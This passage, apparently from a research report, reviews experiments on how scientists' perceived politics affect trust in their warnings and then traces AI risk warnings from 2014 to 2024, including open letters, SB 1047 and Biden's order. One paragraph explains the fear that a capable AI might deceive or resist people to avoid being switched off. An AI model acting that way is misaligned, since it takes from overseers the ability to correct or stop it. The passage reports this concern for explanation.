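The United States also left the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 January 2026, a year after Trump ordered the withdrawal. He accused it of mishandling COVID-19, deferring to China and charging America too much. The WHO had praised China's openness in early 2020, when Chinese officials were withholding information. But it also runs the network through which countries share influenza samples and choose vaccine strains. By leaving, the United States gave up its vote on WHO reforms and its guaranteed place in that network, which is the system most likely to detect the next influenza threat like H5N1.

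## Experiments on the messenger's politics, 2010–2026

In each of the historical cases, the messengers' politics were mixed with the policies they wanted. Carl Sagan opposed the arms build-up and also wanted to scrap most of the world's warheads. Al Gore was a Democrat and also wanted to limit fossil fuels. Experimenters can separate the two by giving randomly chosen groups the same message from different messengers. Any difference between the groups, beyond chance, must then come from the messenger. The experiments are somewhat less realistic, because subjects usually judge an invented stranger on a screen and their answers have no consequences.

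### Whom people count as an expert

Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman (2011) asked about 1,500 American adults whether they would recommend the author of a book to a friend as a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The author was fictional and had excellent academic credentials. He wrote about climate change, nuclear waste or laws that let people carry concealed guns, and argued in some versions that the risk was high and in others that it was low.

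Kahan's team sorted people by values instead of party. Hierarchical people think authority and duties should depend on fixed social roles, and egalitarians disagree. Individualists want people to look after themselves without interference, while communitarians put the needs of the group first. In American politics, hierarchical individualists are mostly on the right and egalitarian communitarians mostly on the left. When an author warned that climate change was dangerous, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists.

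No one had told the participants anything about the author's politics. They judged his expertise by his conclusion, so a scientist who never mentions politics can still lose much of an audience by giving the warning. This may also be why people disagree about what most scientists think, since those who count only scientists who share their view as experts will always find that the experts agree with them.

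### Vaccine debaters who swapped sides

An earlier experiment came closer to testing unexpected messengers. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 1,538 Americans about vaccinating all girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Some people read no arguments, while others read one argument for vaccination and one against, from unnamed experts. The largest group, 1,032 people, saw the same two arguments beside photographs of fictional professors. All the professors were white men, and readers could guess their values from the titles of their books, such as *The War on American Manhood* or *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*.

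The researchers scored everyone, including the professors, on two four-point scales, one for hierarchy (H) and one for individualism (I). Each person was therefore a point on a map, and the researchers could measure how far a reader stood from each professor:

affinity = distance from the vaccine's supporter − distance from its opponent

perceived risk = 1.43 + 0.42H + 0.14I + 0.19 × affinity

A positive affinity means the reader's values are closer to those of the professor who opposes the vaccine. The table shows estimates for typical members of two groups, on a scale from 1 (mostly benefit) to 4 (mostly risk). The first two rows come from a separate model of the people who saw no professors.

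| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments from unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each side's professor takes the expected position | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The professors swap positions | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both professors are equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

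When the professors swapped positions, the gap shrank so much that chance could explain what remained. It shrank because hierarchical individualists saw less risk in the vaccine when a professor like them supported it, and egalitarian communitarians saw more when a professor like them opposed it. An unexpected opponent may reduce support for a cause about as much as an unexpected ally increases it. However, this result is partly built into the equation, which gives affinity the same weight for everyone. The equation also explains only 7% of the variation in people's answers.

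Kahan and colleagues advised against staging such debates, because people who suspect manipulation are likely to turn against the message. They pointed to Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor of Texas, who ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls in 2007. He seemed well suited to calm conservative opposition until it came out that Merck, the vaccine's manufacturer, had contributed to his re-election campaign. The Texas legislature overturned the order. The researchers preferred to have people with varied values arguing on both sides, although their estimates suggest that this would leave more than half of the gap.

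### Backing a policy and backing a candidate

Scientists often worry that they will lose credibility if they say what governments should do. Kotcher, Myers, Vraga and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, tested this by showing 1,235 Americans one of six statements from a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain research finding to a call for a particular policy. The scientist's credibility was equally high for five of the statements, including one in which he asked for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ between the statements.

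He lost nothing by supporting limits on power stations, so people were probably objecting to nuclear power rather than to advocacy itself. Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the results but warned that they were not a "green light" for scientists to say anything they liked, according to the press release *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). Donner had earlier described advocacy as a continuum, arguing that as scientists move from reporting facts towards recommending political tactics, they rely more on their own values and are more likely to alienate people who do not share them.

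The journal *Nature* came close to the far end of that continuum in October 2020, when it endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how learning of the endorsement affected people. He surveyed 4,260 Americans between 28 July and 10 August 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot from *Nature*'s website, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups also read that *Nature* was among the most prestigious scientific journals in the world. Zhang then compared the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump.

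| Change caused by reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

Among Biden supporters, only the 0.11 effect is statistically significant. *Nature* therefore lost a great deal of trust among Trump supporters and gained very little among Biden supporters. The gap between the two groups' views of how well informed the journal was became about three and a half times as wide.

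People sometimes exaggerate their survey answers to show support for their side, so Zhang also offered participants a choice with some practical value. The Delta variant of the coronavirus was spreading quickly, and they could ask for articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites on how well vaccines worked against it. Among Trump supporters, 37% of the control group asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement.

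*Nature*'s endorsement of Biden had no clear effect on anyone's opinion of how he or Trump would handle the pandemic or use scientific advice.

Zhang had also asked people beforehand how likely they thought *Nature* was to have endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure of it. This fits the Bayesian account, in which people revise their opinion of a source when they learn something new about it. If the survey had merely stirred up partisan feeling, prior expectations should not have mattered.

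A political endorsement is evidence of bias, so that account fits less well with the finding that Trump supporters lowered their opinion of *Nature*'s knowledge even more than their opinion of its impartiality. They already doubted that *Nature* was unbiased, so they may have had less room to lower their opinion of its impartiality. Or people who decide that a source is on the other side may rate it lower on everything.

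The experiment shows how learning of the endorsement can affect people's opinions, but not how much the endorsement changed American opinion in 2020, when many people never heard of it. Zhang questioned people only once, so the effect may have faded within days. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed his data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general had also fallen.

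Zhang thinks his results and Kotcher's are compatible, because asking for a policy is a milder form of advocacy than asking for votes. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Kotcher's messenger was an unknown individual talking about climate change, and Zhang's was a famous institution criticising a president many participants had supported.

### Scientists' politics on social media

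Scientists' ordinary political talk online falls between a policy statement and a formal endorsement. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) collected the Twitter posts of about 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They used language models to find posts on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution and racial equality, and to judge which side each post took. By this measure, 44% of the academics had taken a side at least once, compared with 7% of other American users.

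The researchers then showed 1,704 Americans five profiles of fictional scientists, varying their sex, field, seniority and university at random. Each profile included a Twitter biography and a real tweet that together suggested the scientist's politics. The table compares each scientist's credibility with that of a politically neutral one.

| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
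|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

On average, people rated the neutral scientist most credible, and credibility fell as a scientist's politics grew stronger in either direction. A further 2,000 people gave almost the same results. But responses differed by party. Democrats rated Democratic scientists no less credible than neutral ones, while Republicans rated a moderate Republican slightly more credible than a neutral scientist and a strong Republican less credible. A scientist who speaks only to people on one side may therefore see no loss of credibility from being openly partisan, even while losing it with the other side.

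The tweets were real and dealt with different subjects, so the strong Republican's may have been more objectionable than the strong Democrat's. The table therefore does not prove that Democrats are less tolerant than Republicans. The scientist's field made no difference, even when it matched the subject of the tweet.

In a further task, Alabrese and colleagues used only economists and separated the effect of their research from that of their politics. Republicans found an economist less credible when the economist shared research that clashed with their views, even without any sign of the economist's politics. A left-leaning signal increased this loss of credibility, and a right-leaning signal reduced it. Both the research and the political signal mattered, as Kahan's work would suggest.

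The team also tested 135 journalists from several countries, who have more influence than most survey respondents over which scientists the public hears. The journalists rated a strong Republican scientist 33% less credible than a neutral one and were 40% less willing to put that scientist's opinion piece in a newsletter. The reductions for a strong Democrat were 5% and 2%, small enough to be chance. Because 62% of the journalists were liberal, the averages mostly reflect liberal views. Conservative journalists marked down the Democratic scientist by 18% to 28%. The sample is small, so these figures are rough. If they are approximately right, a liberal-leaning newsroom could make a warning look more one-sided than it is by leaving out conservative scientists who share it.

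The researchers surveyed 128 scientists, who predicted that talking about politics would reduce a scientist's credibility more than the experiment had found. Many said they hesitated to share political views online.

### Guessing scientists' politics

Most people who warn of a risk never announce their party, so listeners have to guess it. Altenmüller and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans to place scientists from 20 disciplines on a scale from liberal to conservative. On average, respondents saw every discipline as liberal or moderate. Conservatives most distrusted the scientists they thought most liberal.

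The researchers then compared sociologists, whom people see as liberal, with economists, whom they see as moderate. Among 840 Americans, the correlation between being conservative and trusting sociologists was −0.35. For economists it was −0.07, so conservatives trusted economists nearly as much as liberals did. The team found a similar difference among almost four million Twitter users who followed one of the two main American parties. The odds of following a leading sociologist were about one-sixth as high for Republican followers as for Democratic ones, while the odds of following a leading economist were about half as high. Some of this may reflect interest in money or social problems more than any judgement about the scientists.

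If conservatives distrust scientists because they think scientists are liberal, telling them about conservative scientists ought to help. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025), in *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, tried this and four other approaches in a study of 7,800 Americans. According to the study's supplement, conservatives read one of five short texts:

- Scientists help to protect order and stability in the communities we love.
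- Scientists create jobs and contribute to economic growth.
- More than 70% of conservatives in various surveys have high confidence in scientists.
- Respected conservatives, such as Henry Kissinger, have relied on scientists or been scientists themselves.
- About 400,000 conservative scientists work in the United States.

Participants in a pilot with 201 moderates and conservatives had found the texts believable and suited to a conservative reader, but none of the texts raised trust in the main study. This failure is more informative than most because the journal had agreed to publish the study before anyone knew the results. Bastiaan Rutjens concluded that such short messages were too weak. He said in the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025) that people needed to see what science could contribute to their own lives.

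The study covered 35 scientific fields, and liberals trusted scientists in most of them more than conservatives did, according to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*. In a separate pilot survey of 2,780 people, the gap was widest for climate scientists, followed by scientists in medicine and vaccination and those who study social issues. Liberals and conservatives trusted pharmacologists about equally, and conservatives trusted economists and computer scientists slightly more than liberals did. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend partly on whether a field's findings lead to policies that conservatives dislike, and not only on what people think of scientists. Even so, Dolan (2025) notes in *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* that conservatives' trust was generally high, so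 the gap does not mean that they have rejected science.

Zhang lowered trust with one short message, while Gligorić and colleagues could not raise it with five. Trust may be easier to lose than to win, but the researchers were also trying to change different things. Zhang's large effect was on trust in a single journal, about which many people probably had few opinions, and his effect on trust in scientists in general was roughly a fifth as large. Trust in a whole profession rests on years of news, schooling and family opinion, so a paragraph is unlikely to move it far in either direction. Altenmüller's first experiment, with invented "liberal" and "conservative" institutes, produced large differences in trust because people knew almost nothing about the institutes except their political label.

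The American pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, most of whom trusted scientists and wanted them to take more part in policymaking. The link between right-wing politics and distrust varied by country, and it depended on whether the researchers asked people to call themselves left or right rather than liberal or conservative.

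### Remedies, party leaders and evidence

The strongest evidence that messengers matter less than people suppose comes from experiments that hold the messenger constant. In Campbell and Kay's experiment on solution aversion, all participants read the same forecast of global warming, but Republicans were much more likely to accept it when the proposed remedy was free-market technology instead of government regulation. The remedy did not affect Democrats' answers.

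The forecasters were the same, so their politics cannot have caused that difference. But some Republicans may have rejected the forecast only to express their dislike of regulation, without changing their minds about the temperature. The experiment was also much smaller than Zhang's, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Solution aversion can also look like distrust of a messenger. Kotcher's fictional scientist lost credibility for recommending nuclear power, which suggests that people who dislike a remedy may blame the person who proposes it. A historian who found a survey showing that the public distrusted such a scientist might wrongly conclude that his reputation had caused his proposal to fail. The advertisements with conservative speakers near St. Louis and Atlanta do not show whether any effect came from the speakers or from their remedies, which conservatives also like. None of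 the experiments here varied both the messenger's party and the remedy, so they cannot show which has the larger effect.

Party leaders can also oppose a warning, whoever gives it. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested whether a leader's opposition stops supporters from listening to evidence. They gave 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people had been told that their leader disagreed.

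People roughly added the effect of the argument to the effect of the leader's position. If an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 7, support falls by 3 points, and the argument seems to have failed or even backfired. Without the argument, support would have fallen by 7. Those who warn of a risk might therefore be persuading people even while they lose support overall.

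Tappin's team did not test a political label directly, because the messages did not come from the other party. Participants also had to read the arguments, whereas people in ordinary life can ignore an argument once they know their leader opposes it.

Orchinik and colleagues found that evidence can also improve people's opinion of the messengers. In a survey experiment on 2,545 Americans, they told people how widely climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. People became more likely to believe in human-caused climate change and thought better of the scientists, especially of their skill. This improved opinion could account for up to about 40% of the total effect on belief. That percentage is less certain than the total effect, because the researchers could randomly assign the message but could not control what people then thought of the scientists.

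The consensus message may have worked where Gligorić's five texts failed because it gave people a reason to think that climate scientists were right about something, whereas the five texts mostly described scientists as useful, popular or conservative. Showing that scientists are good at their work may raise their credibility more than vouching for their politics.

### Trust in the messenger and belief in the warning

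Several of these studies found a large effect on trust and little or none on belief. Near the end of Zhang's survey, people read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement had just reported much less trust in *Nature* than other Trump supporters had, but they were not clearly less likely to believe the statement or to think that climate change was real. Republicans' trust in Anthony Fauci had fallen sharply by October 2020, but *Endorsements vs. information* found no partisan difference in responses to his endorsement of a COVID-19 vaccine.

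Altenmüller and colleagues found the same thing when they attributed two policies, financial literacy courses and a television licence, to either sociologists or economists. Conservatives trusted the economists much more, but were no more likely to support a policy when economists recommended it. The researchers suspected that people already had opinions about the policies, so they tried again with a vague policy that "would have positive consequences for society". The scientists' discipline then made a small difference, though the evidence was weak.

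If that explanation is right, a political label should have little effect on a familiar dispute such as climate change, where most people settled their views long ago. It should matter more when a risk is new and technical, because people have little else to judge it by. The HPV experiment supports this. The vaccine had been on the market for about a year, and people with different values disagreed only slightly before they read any arguments. The professors' identities then made a large difference.

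### From a survey answer to a government decision

None of these researchers experimented on legislators or ministers. A government differs from a survey respondent in several ways, including its ability to check a warning for itself. Reagan's economists did not have to decide whether to trust Sherwood Rowland, because they could use the EPA's risk assessment and do their own calculation. A voter who cannot check the science has to rely more on who is speaking, and most of the experiments put participants in that position.

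Researchers also make sure that every participant reads the message, whereas in ordinary life people choose what to read and journalists choose whom to quote. The requests for *Nature*'s articles, the followers on Twitter and the journalists' newsletter choices all suggest that political labels affect these decisions. An experiment that measures only responses to a message therefore misses the harm a label does by keeping people from seeing the message. But a single survey can exaggerate a label's effect by drawing attention to the label just before participants answer questions about trust.

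Even a lasting change in public belief may not change policy. Most Americans believed in global warming in the late 1990s, but the Senate had already voted 95–0 against Kyoto-style terms. Politicians also give some voters more weight than others. A Republican who fears losing a primary will care more about the most committed Republicans than about the national average, so a label that puts off only that group could still decide how that politician votes, while a shift of a few points in the average might have no effect.

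People who saw Trump's vaccine advertisement could get vaccinated without anyone else's agreement, but a treaty or a law needs agreement among people who will bear different burdens. Experiments can show that a political label makes some people less willing to listen, but whether the label delayed a particular law depends on who could block that law and what else they had to lose.

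## AI risk warnings, 2014–2024: open letters and the first political labels

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far exceed human ability. That year, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race, Elon Musk compared AI research to summoning a demon, and a group including the physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce such dangers.

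Their main fear was that a very capable system would pursue the wrong goal. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so engineers train a system to do well on a rough substitute, such as a score. In a weak system, the gap between the substitute and what people want causes minor mishaps. A much stronger system might work out that people would switch it off if they understood what it was doing, and that it could not reach its goal once it was off. It would then have a reason to deceive or resist them, even without malice. Others worried more about people using AI to make weapons, or about companies racing to release systems they did not understand.

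Chemists could test Molina and Rowland's theory by measuring the stratosphere. In 2014 nobody had built an AI system capable of escaping control, so people had little to judge the warnings by except the argument and those making it.

### A letter that asked for research

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in Puerto Rico. It kept journalists out and did not let anyone repeat a participant's remarks without permission, according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers of the nuclear winter conference, by contrast, had hired a public relations firm.

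The open letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mild. It called for more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do". It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, raised the possibility of ending disease and poverty, and asked nothing of governments.

More than 70 people had signed the letter by 11 January, including all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from a Cambridge research centre on extreme risks. Over 11,000 people eventually signed. Among them were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who later became prominent in warning about its risks, and Yann LeCun of Facebook, who became a leading critic of such warnings. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots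 reports that Musk gave $10 million for the research on 15 January.

The organisers chose words that could unite people who built AI with people who feared it. Nothing in the letter suggests that they considered political parties, and they had little need to, since they were not asking any legislature to act.

### State lawmakers before the alarm

State legislators soon passed AI laws, but these dealt with bias, privacy and secrecy. In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. About 65% thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

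Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about how to address AI's risks and how AI should be used. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police using AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

The response rate was about 2%, and legislators already interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. Even a random sample of this size, roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on a difference between the parties. The gaps over regulation and policing are larger than that, but the parties could still differ on questions where they appear to agree.

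Jacobson and colleagues also studied how particular laws passed.

| State law | Main requirement | How Republicans voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Public access to how it works | Unanimously for |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of job interviews | Notice and consent | Broadly for |
| Illinois, 2021: the same subject | Reports on applicants' race | A small group against |
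| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Tests for discrimination | Against, on a party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Divided |

In Idaho, supporters of a bill to regulate software first presented it as a way to prevent racial bias. Opponents replied that the bias did not exist or was only theoretical. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. The amended bill passed unanimously. A lobbyist for bail insurers had helped to draft it, because the software threatened the insurers' business. An established industry that feared AI could therefore persuade Republicans to support regulation.

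The two Colorado bills suggest that academics can help to keep both parties listening. No academics testified on the insurance bill, which set civil rights and consumer groups against the insurance industry. Six supported the facial recognition bill, which won some Republican votes. But the academics may not have made the difference, because that bill dealt with public bodies instead of private insurers and only two witnesses opposed it. Its sponsors also avoided a straightforward fight over criminal justice by covering schools as well as the police, an example of subsystem shopping.

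In the survey, both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to consult on AI's social and ethical effects. Scientists with a new warning about AI could therefore expect both parties to listen.

### The call for a pause

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing resources and legal liability for harm.

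Parts of the letter's wording could appeal to people who did not fear extinction. It raises propaganda and lost jobs before "loss of control of our civilization", and objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a complaint that populists in either party might share. The first paper it cites is by critics of AI companies who were more concerned with present harms.

The institute does not seem to have recruited signatories by party. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. Other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The best-known American politician to sign was Andrew Yang, who had run for president as a Democrat and then founded a third party. Musk,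 the most famous signatory, had urged Americans to vote Republican in the previous November's elections, so his signature made the list more politically varied but also put off many people on the left.

No leading company announced a pause. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation, and cited congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. The letter probably helped, but millions of people were using ChatGPT by then, which gave politicians a separate reason to take an interest.

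### A statement of 22 words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers deliberately kept it short. Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks or how to prevent them, and thought a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message.

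More than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had backed the pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would have liked a sentence about AI's benefits but thought it important for credible people to reject the idea that there was no risk, according to a book passage quoted in *WilliamKiely's Shortform*.

Leaving out a remedy was a good way to avoid solution aversion, because listeners could hardly reject the danger out of dislike for a tax or ban that nobody had proposed. It also made the statement easy to sign. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, argued that the lack of detail attracted company leaders because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do.

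The organisers presented the coalition by profession. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions philosophers, economists, lawyers, Chinese professors and experts on pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The leading names in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Alan Robock, who had revived research on nuclear winter, and Bill McKibben, a well-known climate campaigner. McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

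But the Americans on that list with recognisable politics were mostly liberals, such as McKibben, the law professor Laurence Tribe and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. The organisers had recruited people from many professions and countries but had found few prominent American conservatives to join.

Warnings from AI company leaders might have been especially persuasive, because executives rarely say that their own product could kill everyone. But a listener who thought the leaders wanted publicity or favourable rules would have expected such warnings whether or not the danger was real. Hinton was harder to dismiss on those grounds, because he had just left Google to speak freely about the risks.

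### "A dangerous ideology"

The first determined attempts to discredit the warners came from the left. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the first paper in the institute's references, rejected the proposed pause. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, quotes them as saying that the letter's fears came from "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" that ignored the harm AI was already doing to workers and the public.

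Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should carry great weight in decisions today. It is influential within effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Some of the movement's wealthiest donors concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of their money. The movement's reputation suffered badly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange run by one of those donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed.

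Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. The article, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, identified Musk's foundation as a major donor to the institute. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Émile Torres went further and traced the ambition to build human-level AI to a group of utopian movements with roots in eugenics.

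The origins of an idea do not show whether it is true. The critics had a better argument about attention, because legislators might pass only one major AI law. They also had stronger evidence, since facial recognition errors had already harmed people. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns were compatible and that it had supported rules on present harms, including the EU's AI law. The critics also wanted regulation, such as requiring companies to disclose their training data, but the two sides disagreed over what to regulate first.

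### The congressional fellows

On 13 October 2023, Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* drew wider attention to the money behind the warnings about AI. It described more than a dozen fellows working on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service paid them with money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

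The fellows worked for both parties. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, was preparing AI legislation with one Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow, though Young's worked mainly on biotechnology. Placing fellows with both parties was sensible if the funders wanted to keep the subject from becoming partisan.

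The main accusation was a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Critics feared that the fellows would encourage Congress to require licences for advanced AI, which large companies could obtain more easily than small ones. Open Philanthropy replied that such rules would burden only the companies with the most powerful systems, and Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June, which complicates the charge of regulatory capture. Horizon said it did not select fellows for their beliefs, but Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks.

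Other outlets retold the story to suit their audiences. TYT (2023), a progressive news show, spoke of Silicon Valley billionaires. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, in the right-wing magazine The New American, repeated the warning about monopolies. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called the organisation "left-wing" and added that Moskovitz and Tuna had given overwhelmingly to Democrats. Progressives and conservatives could both criticise the moneyed interests involved, but only a conservative outlet had a reason to add a political label.

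Republicans did not immediately stop listening to the warnings after the disclosures. The month before, Mitt Romney had told a Senate hearing that testimony from experts, including one from a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, had confirmed his fear that AI was "a very dangerous development". In April 2024, he and three other senators, one of them also a Republican, proposed federal oversight of AI's most extreme risks.

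### "Doomers"

In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believed in the danger, and "bootleggers", who hoped to profit from the rules. The terms come from Prohibition, when both groups wanted to keep bars closed. That October, his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. Supporters of faster AI development increasingly called people who warned about AI "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

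The label "doomer" implies that someone's temperament would lead them to predict disaster whatever the evidence, which in the Bayesian model means a high rate of false alarms. People of any party could use it. In May 2023, Hendrycks complained about the belief, even among AI researchers, that there were only "a handful of doomers". The word became more common after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that November. Two of the directors had links to effective altruism, and many people blamed the movement for the dismissal, although the board said it acted because Altman had not been candid with it. Altman returned within days.

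The attacks moved closer to party politics in July 2024, when Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump, partly because of his technology policies. The same month J. D. Vance, a Republican senator soon to become Trump's running mate, suggested at a hearing that large companies were talking up the dangers of AI to get rules that would protect them from competitors.

### California's SB 1047

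In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill based on the researchers' warnings. In its final form, SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down a model under their control. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill.

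The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. California legislators often abstain instead of voting no, but Republicans clearly did not organise against it. By August the bill had divided almost every group that might have been expected to stay united.

| | For the bill | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic politicians | Wiener and most Democrats in the legislature | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna |
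| Prominent Trump supporters | Musk | Andreessen's investment firm |
| AI companies | Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| AI scientists | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng |

Many of the opponents' arguments were about the remedy. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected to making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. She feared this would discourage companies from releasing models that anyone could download and change, which would hurt universities and small firms. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Supporters replied that it mostly required large companies to do what they had already promised.

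Wiener and his allies tried to answer the objections and reduce the suspicion of self-interest. Wiener dropped a proposed new agency from the bill and removed the state's power to sue over careless practices that had not yet caused a catastrophe. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Hendrycks gave up his stake in a start-up that sold AI safety services after critics pointed out that the bill might bring it customers.

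Both houses passed the final version, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that the bill would regulate models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a Democrat's bill that both Pelosi and Trump-supporting investors opposed, so party labels do not explain the veto. More likely reasons are the industry's importance to California and real doubts about the bill's design. The "doomer" label may have made it easier for politicians to oppose scientists as eminent as Hinton and Bengio, but those politicians could also cite scientists who disagreed with the two. Newsom was willing to regulate the industry, especially where the harm was already visible. That month he signed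 more than a dozen other AI bills, mostly on narrower problems such as faked images and election deception.

### Biden's order and the Republican platform

The parties had begun to divide nationally a year earlier, over an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report to the government when they trained very powerful models and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time.

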